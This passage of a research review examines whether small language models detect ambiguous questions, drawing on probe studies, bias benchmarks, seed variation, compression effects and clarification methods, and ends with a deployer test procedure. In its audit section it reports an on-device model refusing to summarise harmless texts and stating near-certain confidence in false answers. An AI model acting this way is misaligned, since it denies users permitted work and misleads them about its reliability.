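The table gives the probes' accuracy, where guessing would score 0.50. Some of the models use only part of their parameters for each piece of text, so the table lists both the total and the active number of parameters.

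| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Average accuracy | Range over the six contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.50–0.71 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 109 | 17 | 0.74 | 0.43–1.00 |

Li and colleagues conclude that these states become robust above about 10 billion parameters. But they tested no models between 0.6 and 14 billion, a range that includes nearly all the small models people use. The trend also depends on whether one counts total or active parameters, since a model with 3 billion active parameters scored higher than one with 14 billion.

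None of the six contrasts concerns the kind of question the model faces. The two sides of each contrast differ in fixed phrases, so a classifier that saw only word counts should separate them almost perfectly. The near-perfect scores of the larger Qwen models may therefore show only that the probes can still detect the instruction's wording at the end of the prompt. Li and colleagues argue against such shortcuts by testing the trained probes on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions unlike the training questions, where the Qwen models averaged 81%. However, they put the same instructions before the new questions, so the probes could still have relied on the fixed phrases.

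The 0.6-billion-parameter model's low score is more interesting, because the phrases were in its prompt and a probe still couldn't reliably tell them apart. The method may partly explain this. With 400 prompts per contrast and a fifth of them held out, each score rests on about 80 prompts and has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. The published figure is the best of 28 layers, and if 28 probes guessed independently at random, the best would average about 61%. On the other hand, probes for strict versus exploratory instructions scored between 39% and 48% at all ten layers Li and colleagues list. Scores consistently below 50% could arise if the two halves of a pair fell on opposite sides of the split between training and test data, as probably happened to the word classifier on SUM. This would lower a small model's scores but hardly affect a model whose probes had a strong signal.

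Llama-4-Scout averaged only 0.74 despite having 109 billion parameters, but that average is weak evidence either way on whether size is enough. All the published scores for this model and for Qwen3-235B-A22B are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that each rests on about seven test prompts. Random guessing gets at least five out of seven right 23% of the time, so a probe that had learned nothing could easily reach 0.71 at one of 48 layers. Chance can't explain Qwen3-235B-A22B's results, because most of its probes were perfect at nearly every layer listed.

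Li and colleagues used probes to read the audience's expertise from the activations of the 14- and 30-billion-parameter models, but steering the activations along the corresponding direction hardly changed how technical the replies were. So even if probes really could read expertise better from larger models, that would not show that larger models make more use of it.

### How Pythia models resolve ambiguous words

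Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, controlled better for training by using Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters that all learned from the same text. They gave the models pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how related the two uses of "lamb" were, from 1 to 5. Rivière and Trott measured the distance between a model's activations for "lamb" in the two sentences, then calculated the share of the variation in people's ratings that this distance explained ($R^2$).

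The share was 0.15 for the model with 14 million parameters, 0.524 for the one with 410 million and 0.598 for the best model, which had 6.9 billion. The comparable figure for agreement among people was 0.64. The 29-fold increase from 14 million to 410 million parameters added 0.37 to the share, while the next 29-fold increase, to 12 billion, added only about 0.05. Size therefore had a large effect here, but most of the gain came at sizes well below those of the models people run on phones.

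Rivière and Trott also examined how the models linked "lamb" to "marinated". Language models have components called attention heads, which control how much each earlier word affects the processing of the current one. In the 14-million-parameter model, two heads in the third layer gave a lot of weight to the word that settled the noun's meaning. In these sentences that word always came immediately before the noun, so a head that gave a lot of weight to whatever word came just before would have done the same.

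Rivière and Trott inserted a filler, as in "friendly sort of lamb", to separate the possibilities. One of the two heads then attended mainly to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly". They also changed the clue's part of speech by using a verb, as in "He polished the case" and "He filed the case". The 14-million-parameter model used almost entirely different heads for noun and verb clues. The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that attended to the clue after both kinds of change.

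The smaller network relied more on the clue's position, while the larger one had attention heads that attended to the clue in different positions, which is close to what the surface-feature view predicts. But the evidence that the larger model used those heads is weak. When Rivière and Trott disabled the two heads in the 14-million-parameter model, its score at its best layer fell by about a fifth. Disabling six of the most robust heads in the 410-million-parameter model had a tiny effect on average and no measurable effect at its best layer. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, so others may have performed the same function.

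The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, had nearly reached its final score after 1.4% of its training, while the larger models kept improving. The rest of the training evidently did little for it, much as longer training did not help the narrow networks that Huang and colleagues studied. Nine more models of the same size, with different random starting points, improved at about the same point in training, but the most important attention head was in the third layer in about half of them and in the fourth in the rest.

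Each of these sentences contains the clue that settles the word's meaning, and the models had to use it. A model asked an undated question about *Casino Royale* has to notice that a clue is missing, and models could become able to do that at a very different size.

### Width and distance

In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026), Xu tested whether the distances between a layer's activations align more closely with the directions the output layer uses than with random directions. Across ten models, the small ones (width of at most 1,024) gradually lost this alignment during training, while the large ones kept it.

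The result is hard to apply to ambiguity. Pythia-410M has a width of exactly 1,024, so it belongs to the group that loses alignment, yet it distinguished word meanings nearly as well as a model 29 times its size. Most models with 3 or 4 billion parameters are too wide to be in that group. Qwen3-4B, for example, has a width of 2,560.

In November 2026, Xu released a version that asks a different question under the title *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. The claim about size should therefore be credited to the May version only. The later version is a useful warning about measuring representations by distance. Suppose a model is evenly split between starting its reply with "Which" and starting it with "The". Raising the score of one word by $\epsilon$ and lowering the other's by $\epsilon$ changes the prediction by about

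$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}$$

in terms of KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The same change to the scores of two words that the model would never choose has almost no effect. Both changes move the scores by the same distance, but only the first could turn a direct answer into a clarifying question.

In ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, Xu changed the final activations along the directions that the output layer amplifies least. Compared with random changes of the same length, these changes moved the scores less but altered the predictions several times as much on average. A small distance between the activations for ambiguous and clear questions is therefore weak evidence that the difference doesn't matter, whatever the size of the model. This applies to Itai and colleagues' finding that the two were close together in Qwen3-4B, although they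 measured earlier layers than Xu did.

### Representations that change during a conversation

Size can also affect how much a representation responds to context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Google's Gemma 3 models yes/no questions together with an answer, and trained a probe to tell factual answers from false ones. They included prompts in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives reversed answers, so that the probe would have to track factuality and not just the expected reply. They then added up, over all questions $q$, how much higher the probe scored the factual answer $a^+$ than the false answer $a^-$:

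$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big]$$

A negative margin means that the probe now classifies the false answers as the more factual ones.

In one conversation, the model plays a character who describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the margin for questions about chakras went from positive to negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed positive. The 12-billion model showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion model showed little reliable change. Lampinen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the difference is due to size itself or to the 4-billion model's weaker ability to process context.

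A stable representation of question regimes isn't always desirable. If a user mentions that they have just watched the Daniel Craig film and then asks when *Casino Royale* came out, the question is clear, and a model that still treated it as ambiguous would be failing to use that context. The 4-billion-parameter model's stability could therefore be a weakness. The reversals in the larger models still make their probes harder to trust, because a direction that marks one thing at the start of a conversation can mark something else later. Steering the 27-billion-parameter model also had opposite effects on its answers about chakras before and after the conversation.

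The study tests factuality rather than ambiguity, since every question has one right answer, but the researchers took a precaution that other size comparisons need. They wanted to repeat the conversation tests on Qwen3-14B, but it answered only 52.2% of the questions about machine consciousness correctly even without a conversation, so they had no reliable baseline for measuring a change. They limited its test to opposite day, where its representations did reverse. A study of ambiguity has the same problem if a small model can't answer the clear versions of a question.

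### Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on BanglaBBQ

The models' replies in *BanglaBBQ* (Gomes, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) show the effect of size more clearly. The test applies BBQ's format to stereotypes found in Bangladesh, in English and Bangla, and includes 360 new templates and 140 adapted from BBQ. As in BBQ, the "ambiguous" items leave out the information needed to answer, so the right choice is "unknown".

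Gomes and colleagues gave the model each item three times, with the three options in a different order each time, and took the majority answer. A model that always picked the first option would choose a different answer each time and score zero. Always picking the first option probably explains the Qwen2.5 models' results on BBQ, but it can't explain the results here. The table shows how often the two Qwen3 models correctly chose "unknown" when the text didn't contain the answer.

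| Templates | Language | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | English | 16.9% | 46.1% | 29.2 |
| New | Bangla | 6.9% | 55.4% | 48.5 |
| Adapted from BBQ | English | 64.3% | 85.8% | 21.5 |
| Adapted from BBQ | Bangla | 32.3% | 70.7% | 38.4 |

The larger model did better in all four comparisons. When the text contained the answer, both models were at least 96% accurate on the new templates, so the smaller one could read the stories. It went wrong by naming someone when nothing in the text justified doing so, as Llama3.2-3B did on the original BBQ.

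The larger model also had lower bias scores, because it chose "unknown" more often. Dividing the ambiguous bias score by the error rate removes this effect. On the new English templates, the result is 0.425/0.831 = 0.51 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.293/0.539 = 0.54 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Both models therefore followed the stereotype about 76% of the time when they named someone.

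In English, the choice of templates made a bigger difference than the size of the model. Qwen3-4B scored 47 points higher on the adapted templates than on the new ones, while the two model sizes differed by 21 to 29 points. The adapted templates differ from the new ones in scenario and structure, and they come from a test that has been public for years, so it's unclear which of these helped. A single score for each size would hide the fact that Qwen3-4B withheld an answer more often on the adapted English templates than Qwen3-8B did on the new ones.

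A model of any size may also fail because of the prompt. In a pilot, Qwen3-4B almost never chose a literal Bangla translation of "unknown", so Gomes and colleagues replaced it with "not enough information". They also tried two other wordings of the English prompt, but 21% of Qwen3-4B's replies to one and 62% to the other were invalid, and they reported its results only for the original wording. Changing the wording changed the ranking of the other models' bias scores in Bangla. A different prompt might therefore change the comparison between the two sizes.

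GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, chose "unknown" on only 37% of the new English items and 38% of the Bangla ones, less often than Qwen3-8B in both languages. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, so this result can't show how size affects the answers. It does show that a model can follow the text almost perfectly and still name someone without evidence.

### The same size and data with different results

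All of these comparisons rely on the assumption that each model is typical of its size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training many networks of the same size on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

In one experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit the training examples. The correct rule for English moves the main auxiliary verb, while a surface rule moves the first auxiliary. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the correct rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" and the surface rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" On the test sentences, a network that always uses the correct rule scores 100%, and one that always uses the surface rule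 scores 0%.

Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks with three layers and 80 with six. The scores of the three-layer networks clustered around 70%, so most of them applied neither rule consistently. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they relied completely on the surface rule. None of the three-layer networks did this, which doesn't fit the idea that small networks learn surface rules and large ones learn the real structure. On this task, larger networks were more likely to follow one rule consistently, and chance helped determine which one.

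An average hides this difference. If a share $q$ of networks succeeds with accuracy $a$ and the rest have accuracy $b$, the average is

$$qa + (1-q)b$$

An average score of 70% across 80 networks could mean that every network scores 70%, or that 56 score 100% and 24 score 0%. The networks in the first group would be unreliable on every question, while the second group would include 56 that had learned the correct rule.

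Comparing one small model with one large one is even riskier. If 70% of training runs succeed at each size, the two models will differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of comparisons, even though size has no effect. If the larger size instead raises the success rate from 50% to 90%, the large model will succeed and the small one fail in only 45% of comparisons. Both will have the same result in 50%, and only the small one will succeed in the other 5%.

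Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in real language models. Training dozens of them from scratch would have been too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training. A tenth of the new training text came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Some of the 80 runs of the smaller model clustered near 0% because they didn't reply in the multiple-choice format, and the others scored around 25% (the level of guessing) or better. The larger model learned the format consistently. All 80 runs of the smaller model also learned it when more than 20% of the text came from MMLU.

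Neither task requires a network to detect ambiguous questions. In the grammar task, the sentences are unambiguous, but the training data fits two different rules. The film questions pose a similar problem. Those that include a year are usually clear, so only unusual test cases can distinguish a model that checks for a year from one that recognizes ambiguity. The random seed could affect the results for film questions too.

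### Size or training

Size still mattered in *Random Scaling*. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. One-layer networks never succeeded at that length, however wide they were, although they were perfect on the lengths used in training. With three or more layers, some runs succeeded, and the success rate rose with size. A task can therefore have a minimum size, but that minimum may be far below the size at which most runs succeed, so a single failed run is poor evidence that a network is too small.

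Training can make as much difference as size. In the grammar experiment, average accuracy rose from near 0% to about 80% once 10% of the training sentences had a structure that favours the correct rule. Even when all the sentences had that structure, some networks still learned the surface rule. Small Phi and Qwen models of about the same size performed very differently on BBQ, and a little extra training removed most of the Phi models' caution.

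Rivière and Trott kept the training text the same and still found a large difference between model sizes, which is good evidence that size matters, though mostly below 410 million parameters. The Qwen3 results on BanglaBBQ are the best evidence for an effect between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but they concern the models' replies. Both models could have equally good internal signals and differ in when they choose "unknown". Wang and colleagues' probes for types of financial ambiguity did about equally well from 4 to 32 billion parameters, which suggests little internal change in this range, though the probes may have relied on wording.

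The theorem on storing several continuations doesn't settle the dispute either, because it concerns storing the answers, not representing the fact that there are several. Judging from related tasks, a model with a few billion parameters is probably large enough to represent simple cases of ambiguity, and its training strongly influences whether it does so and whether it asks for clarification. Nobody has measured how the share of successful training runs changes with model size for ambiguous questions.

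### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A fair comparison should use the same training text and later training at every size. Models from one family don't always meet this condition, because developers may give their small models more text or different examples. Size also needs a clear definition. Qwen3-30B-A3B stores 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, so it could count as large for storing facts but small for the computation it does on each word.

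Comparisons across model sizes can mislead if they ignore other factors, as the geometry of activations illustrates. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances between the activations for a prompt resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Size had a small effect overall, but the direction of the effect differed between subjects. The effect appeared mostly in the first few layers and at the very end. A study that used only the final layer, or only one subject, could have reached a different conclusion about size. The paper recommends reporting size together with the model family, the subject and the layer.

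Probes should also be compared on equal terms. Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 activations per layer and Qwen3-14B has 5,120, so a probe on the larger model has five times as many inputs. Researchers can reduce both to the same number of dimensions before fitting the probe. They should choose the layer using questions that aren't in the test set, because otherwise a model with more layers has more chances to get a high score. They should also test every model on the same number of items and avoid splitting a minimal pair between the training and test sets.

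The questions should cover all four combinations of year and regime, and every model should pass the knowledge check on the same questions. Using only questions where the smallest model passes this check makes the comparison fairer but overrepresents famous films. Researchers could instead teach every model about the same invented films during training.

Comparisons also need several training runs at each size. If half of the small runs and 90% of the large ones succeed, 20 runs per size would give a difference of 40 points with a standard error of about 13, which is unlikely to be chance. With five runs per size, the standard error would be about 26 points. Resetting the last layers, as Zhao and colleagues did, reduces the compute needed for repeated runs, but it leaves the earlier layers the same in every run. If the signal of ambiguity forms in those layers, this method would mostly measure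 variation in how the model uses that signal.

The researchers should record the probe's score and the model's replies in each run. If the probe separates the regimes equally well at every size but only the larger models reply by asking which film the user means, size affects how models use the signal. If the probe fails in most small-model runs, even though those models answer the clear versions correctly, size affects how models represent the regimes. Success in some small-model runs and failure in others would show that small models can represent the regimes but don't reliably learn to.

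## What this means for small models in use

For someone using a phone app, whether a model recognises ambiguity or matches a cue matters only if it affects whether the replies are right. It can do so when users word their questions differently from those in the developer's test set. AmbigQA's clear questions, for example, have added years and full titles, while a user may just type "casino royale release date".

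### How a test score can hide the cause

Let $c$ be the share of questions on which a cue points to the right response. If a model responds correctly to a share $a$ of those questions and a share $b$ of the others, then

$$\text{accuracy} = c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

Suppose the cue is a year in the question, and it indicates the correct type of response for 90% of the test set but only 50% of users' questions. Suppose also a cue-matcher responds correctly to 98% of questions when the cue is right and 10% when it is wrong, while a model with a regime representation responds correctly to 89% in both cases.

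| Model | Test set | Live questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-matcher | 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 10% = 89.2% | 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 10% = 54% |
| Model with a regime representation | 89% | 89% |

The cue-matcher scores slightly higher on the test and then fails on nearly half of the live questions. A test set ten times as large wouldn't reveal this if it had the same kind of questions. The developer would have to score the questions with a misleading cue separately, such as those about the 2022 *Pinocchio* and *Pulp Fiction*, where the cue-matcher scores 10% and the other model 89%.

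A model with both a regime representation and a crude rule about years would fall in between. With $a$ at 92% and $b$ at 60%, it would score 89% on the test and 76% in use.

A good test score can fail to carry over to practical use. Phi-4-Mini was one of the two most cautious small models on BBQ. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) gave it medical questions with an option to abstain, and its reported abstention rates were 1% or lower, although it answered only 33% to 41% of the questions correctly. Its BBQ score was therefore a poor guide to its caution on these questions. This doesn't prove that Phi-4-Mini matched a cue on BBQ, because the two tests involve different reasons to abstain. The correct answer on BBQ is "unknown" when the text leaves something out, whereas a model should abstain from a medical question when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

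### An outside audit of Apple's on-device model

Apple lets app developers use a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on the user's device. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested it in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* through the public interface those developers use. They point out that Apple's benchmark results include specialised versions that outside developers can't use.

The model answered 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. These questions are unanswerable, like the one about *Starlight Reverie*, but the model's stated confidence in its answers was always at least 80 out of 100. It refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. However, it refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts, while three open models of similar size refused none. Apple's more permissive setting changed the outcome for only one of 304 texts.

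Making the model uniformly more or less cautious would not fix both problems. The model may respond to the type of task, answering anything that looks like a factual question and treating some texts as sensitive. It may also have an internal signal that a premise is false but not act on it. The audit could not distinguish between these explanations because the interface doesn't expose the model's activations.

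The three open models gave confident answers to far fewer of the false-premise questions than Apple's model did: 26% for Gemma-3-4B, 13% for Llama-3.2-3B and 7% for Ministral-3B. So a model of this size doesn't have to behave as Apple's did. The comparison isn't quite even, because Apple's model had to fit its reply into a fixed format, which may have made it harder to object to the question. The count also leaves out answers with a stated confidence below 80.

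Users had almost no way to notice the errors. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 99 out of 100 whether its answer was right or wrong. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 features that a user could see, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

### Compression to 4 bits

The model on a phone is often a compressed copy of the one its developer tested. Four-bit quantization saves memory by storing each parameter as one of 16 values. In *Fairness is Not Silence* (2025), a version of their BBQ audit, Manduru and Domeniconi compressed several small models this way and reran the test.

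They report changes relative to each model's original F1 score. The last column of the table applies those changes to the original scores.

| Model | Category and context | F1 before | Change | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Age, ambiguous | 8.8% | +118% | 19% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Nationality, ambiguous | 8.5% | +113% | 18% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Race and economic status, ambiguous | 8.5% | +162% | 22% |
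| Llama3.2-3B | Race and economic status, disambiguated | 73.9% | −12% | 65% |
| Phi-4-Mini | Disability, ambiguous | 57.0% | −72% to −80% | 11–16% |
| Phi-4-Mini | Disability, disambiguated | 97.3% | −72% to −80% | 19–27% |

Llama3.2-3B more than doubled its score on these ambiguous contexts, but it still scored below the 33% expected from uniform guessing if the scored classes are the letters A, B and C. Random changes in its answers could explain the gain. The uncompressed model almost never chose "unknown", which is always right in ambiguous contexts, so random changes would tend to raise its score. They would lower its scores in disambiguated contexts, which did fall by 3% to 12%.

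Phi-4-Mini lost most of the ability that had set it apart. Its bias score for disability also rose by about 7 points. If the rise was in ambiguous contexts, some of it may simply reflect a higher error rate, because BBQ multiplies the bias score by the error rate in those contexts.

A loss this large could have come from a faulty conversion or from replies that the scoring program couldn't read, so it doesn't show that 4-bit storage always removes caution. Manduru and Domeniconi also tested only one compression method. Qwen2.5-3B hardly changed, but it nearly always picks A, so it had little caution to lose. Results for the full model are therefore weak evidence about the compressed copy on a user's phone.

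### A probe that decides when to ask

One remedy is to let a probe, rather than the model, decide when to ask for clarification. Kamiński and colleagues built such a system for the conversations in which users reveal a task one detail at a time. At each turn, a probe estimates the probability that information is missing. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system adds an instruction to ask one clarifying question. Otherwise, the model replies as usual.

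In the conversation about selling muffins, the user first mentioned the 6 trays. The probe gave a probability of 0.995, and Qwen3.5-9B asked how many muffins were on each tray. After the user answered, the probability was 0.79, and the model asked for the price. After the user gave the price, the probability dropped to 0.35, although the user hadn't yet mentioned giving a quarter of the muffins away. The model calculated $144, and corrected this to $108 when the user added that fact.

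Across four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, 74% to 88% of the gate's interventions came when information was missing. For a gate that intervened equally often but at random, the figure was 54% to 58%. The table shows how often the conversations ended with the task done correctly.

| Set-up | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76% | 60% | 51% | 81% |
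| Random gate | 51% | 54% | 30% | 58% |
| Probe gate | 69% | 68% | 58% | 85% |
| Gate that knows when information is missing | 72% | 68% | 66% | 86% |
| Recap of all the user's messages before the final answer | 84% | 83% | 63% | 86% |

The probe gate helped Granite and Gemma, hurt Qwen and made no clear difference to Ministral. A better detector would add little, since even a gate with perfect knowledge did worse than no gate for Qwen. In 62% to 77% of the conversations with the probe gate, the model asked at least one question about something the simulated user had no information on. Answering too early did little harm, because the models usually revised their answers when the missing details arrived. Repeating what the user had said worked at least as well as the probe gate for all four models.

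For single questions, Kamiński and colleagues trained the probe on some types of question and used it on others. The gate beat the unassisted model but did worse than a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary. In the two models they examined more closely, the gate intervened on 94% to 99% of the maths problems and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Within most of the datasets, the probe still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones more often than chance, but the cutoff was wrong. A deployer who copied a cutoff from a published test could have the same problem even with an unchanged probe.

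This remedy works only if the small model's activations contain a signal that information is missing, even if the model doesn't act on it. Whether models under 5 billion parameters have such a signal for ambiguity is disputed. But word counts did about as well as the probe on these conversations, so a gate based on word counts might not need a signal from the model. Kamiński and colleagues don't recommend their gates as a safeguard, because simple prompts did as well or better.

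### Comparing repeated answers

A deployer without access to a model's activations can still ask it the same question several times. Pandey and colleagues sampled several replies from Apple's model and withheld the answer when the replies disagreed. This reduced confident answers to false-premise questions from 75% to 3% and raised accuracy on the questions the model did answer from 43% to 83%. The method requires more computation and leaves more questions unanswered.

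Resampling works on *Starlight Reverie* if the model invents a different author each time, and it doesn't need the model to represent the regime. But it can miss an ambiguous question when the model always picks the same reading, such as giving the date of the 2006 *Casino Royale* every time.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, use only two replies to decide whether to withhold a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. They ask the question once as written and once with "I don't know" added as an option in a random position, and withhold the answer if the model's choice changes. They tried this on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their average results imply that the method withheld half of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones.

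The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one set of questions, Qwen3-4B switched from a wrong answer to "I don't know" twice and to a different option 21 times. The method therefore works by detecting unstable choices, and it doesn't need the model to report its uncertainty. But some wrong answers are stable. A model that always picks A would change its answer only when "I don't know" was listed first, so the method would accept 80% of its answers.

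### Detecting ambiguity by rewording the question

Small changes to a question's wording might lead a model to a different reading from its usual one. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven fixed rules to make such changes. Some replace a word with a synonym or expand "who's" to "who is". Others add an opening such as "Quick question" or change "who" to "which person". The paper avoids having a language model paraphrase the question, because the model might settle on one reading. If a paraphrase of the undated *Casino Royale* question mentioned Daniel Craig, for example, it would remove the ambiguity before anyone had measured it.

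The detector collects five answers to the original question and one to each variant, then uses another model to judge how far each pair of answers agrees. From the resulting table of agreement $A$, with row totals on the diagonal of $D$, it calculates

$$U = \sum_{q} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_q)$$

where the $\lambda_q$ are the eigenvalues of $I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$. In the simplest case, $U$ just counts the different answers. If every answer gives the 2006 date, $U$ is 1, and if some give the 2006 date and others the 1967 date, with no partial agreement between them, $U$ is 2.

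With Qwen3-4B, the rewording detector had an AUROC of 0.63 on AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage and 0.62 on questions from conversations. Asking the model directly whether the question was ambiguous gave 0.53 and 0.54. Rewording worked better than asking, but it is still a weak test. Larger models didn't reliably improve it, since Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B scored only 0.50 and 0.52 on the AmbigQA questions.

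This method requires the model to have more than one answer available and to switch between them when the wording changes, but it doesn't require a state that tracks ambiguity. In a test on questions about images, the detector missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions. For 69 of these, the model gave at most two different answers across all the variants. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes adopts the most obvious reading without signalling it, and that surface changes then don't shift it to another. The detector also flagged 46 of 180 clear questions as ambiguous. Many of these involved counting or fine visual detail, so the answers probably varied because the model was unsure.

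These rates matter more when ambiguity is less common. In that test, three quarters of the questions were ambiguous, and 89% of the flagged ones really were. If only 10% of a deployer's questions were ambiguous and the error rates stayed the same, the figure would be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.696}{0.1 \times 0.696 + 0.9 \times 0.256} = 23\%$$

and more than three quarters of the resulting clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

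Chen and colleagues also used the detector to improve answers. They showed Qwen3-4B its own conflicting answers to the reworded questions and told it to settle on one. Exact matches with the reference answers rose from 12% to 27% on the ambiguous AmbigQA questions, but also from 16% to 34% on the unambiguous ones. Showing the model additional answers to the original question produced about half of these gains. The procedure therefore seems to help with uncertainty in general, not just ambiguity. It also makes the model commit to an answer when the user might have preferred a clarifying question.

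### Separating ambiguity from instability

If a model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, the question may be ambiguous, or the model may not know the answer. Asking "Which film do you mean?" helps only in the first case. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, measure these two causes separately for questions about medical databases. For example, "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" could refer to patients' age now or when they were diagnosed.

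One system first lists possible readings of the question, then produces several answers for each. If the readings differ but the answers within each reading agree, the question is ambiguous. If the readings are similar but the answers vary, the model is unstable. Subtracting the uncertainty about readings from the total uncertainty often gave impossible negative values, so the system uses a matrix method to remove the part of the similarity between answers that the readings explain.

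They tested five large models on 109 questions in four set-ups, for a total of 2,180 replies, and split both scores at the median.

| Ambiguity | Instability | Proposed action | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answer automatically | 1.5% |
| High | Low | Ask the user to clarify | 3.3% |
| Low | High | Have a person review the answer | 3.8% |
| High | High | Clarify and review | 8.9% |

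The last group contained a quarter of the replies but 48 of the 95 errors, so reviewing only that group would catch about half of the errors. However, each question appears 20 times in the data, so a few difficult questions could account for many of the errors. The study also did not test whether clarification would have prevented them. The overall spread of the answers predicted errors about as well as the new instability score (AUROC 0.69 versus 0.65).

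This approach needs a model to write out the different readings, which is harder than having an internal signal of ambiguity. Here Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large commercial model, wrote the readings and another model answered. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi expect weaker models to produce worse readings. Tang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B suggest the same, since few of the answers it first listed for ambiguous questions were valid ones that it knew. On a phone without a connection, a small model would have to both write the readings and answer.

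### A small model that clarifies prompts for a larger one

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Model Helps Resolve Semantic Ambiguity of LLM Prompt*, instead use a small model to clarify prompts for a larger one. Llama-3.2-1B looks for unclear points in a prompt, such as a pronoun that could refer to two things, and interprets each point twice. The system keeps both interpretations if they are similar, and the small model reconciles them if they conflict. The larger model then receives the original prompt with the small model's explanation.

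This method raised the average accuracy of three larger models on five reasoning tests by 7 to 8 points over the plain prompt, and by 1.5 to 2 points over the best competing method. Replacing Llama-3.2-1B with GPT-4o added only another 1.7 points on three of the tests. Some of the biggest gains were on pronoun puzzles, where GPT-4o-mini improved from 72% to 85%.

These results don't show that a 1-billion-parameter model can detect an ambiguous question. Each test question has one right answer, so the system never needs to leave two readings open, and it never asks the user anything. Given the undated *Casino Royale* question, it might write that the user means the 2006 film, and so hide the ambiguity from a larger model that would have detected it.

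The system relies on the small model to find unclear points, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured only the larger model's final accuracy. A small model that found something "unclear" in every prompt might do just as well. When they removed the explanations and kept only the step that finds unclear points, the average gain on three tests fell from about 8 points to 2. Most of the benefit came from the explanations, which could help by adding useful reasoning whether or not the prompt was ambiguous.

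### A test procedure for deployers

A deployer can find out whether a small model depends on surface cues without access to its activations.

1. Test the exact version that users will get, including its compression, prompt and reply format.
2. Collect several hundred questions of the kind users really ask. Have two people label each one as clear, ambiguous, underspecified or unanswerable, and set aside those on which they disagree.
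3. List the cues that usually go with the right response, such as a year, a longer text or an option's position. For each cue, write at least 100 questions where it points the wrong way, and shuffle the options in multiple-choice questions.
4. Run the knowledge check on the ambiguous questions, so that missing facts don't look like a failure to notice ambiguity.
5. Record whether each reply answers, lists several readings, asks a question or declines. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain and then clarify, likewise scores refusals separately from the clarifications that follow.
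6. Compare accuracy where the cue is right with accuracy where it is wrong. With 100 questions in each group, a gap of 15 points or more is unlikely to be due to chance.
7. Estimate how often the cue is right in real use, and put that share into the formula $c\,a + (1-c)\,b$ to predict the model's accuracy there.
8. If the result is too low, try a one-line instruction or a recap of the conversation before building a detector. Set any detector's cutoff on real questions, and check how many of its interventions are unnecessary.
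9. Repeat the test whenever the model, its compression or its prompt changes.

If the model still fails to detect ambiguity, the app can instruct it to include its interpretation of the question in the answer, so that a user who meant something else can see the mistake.
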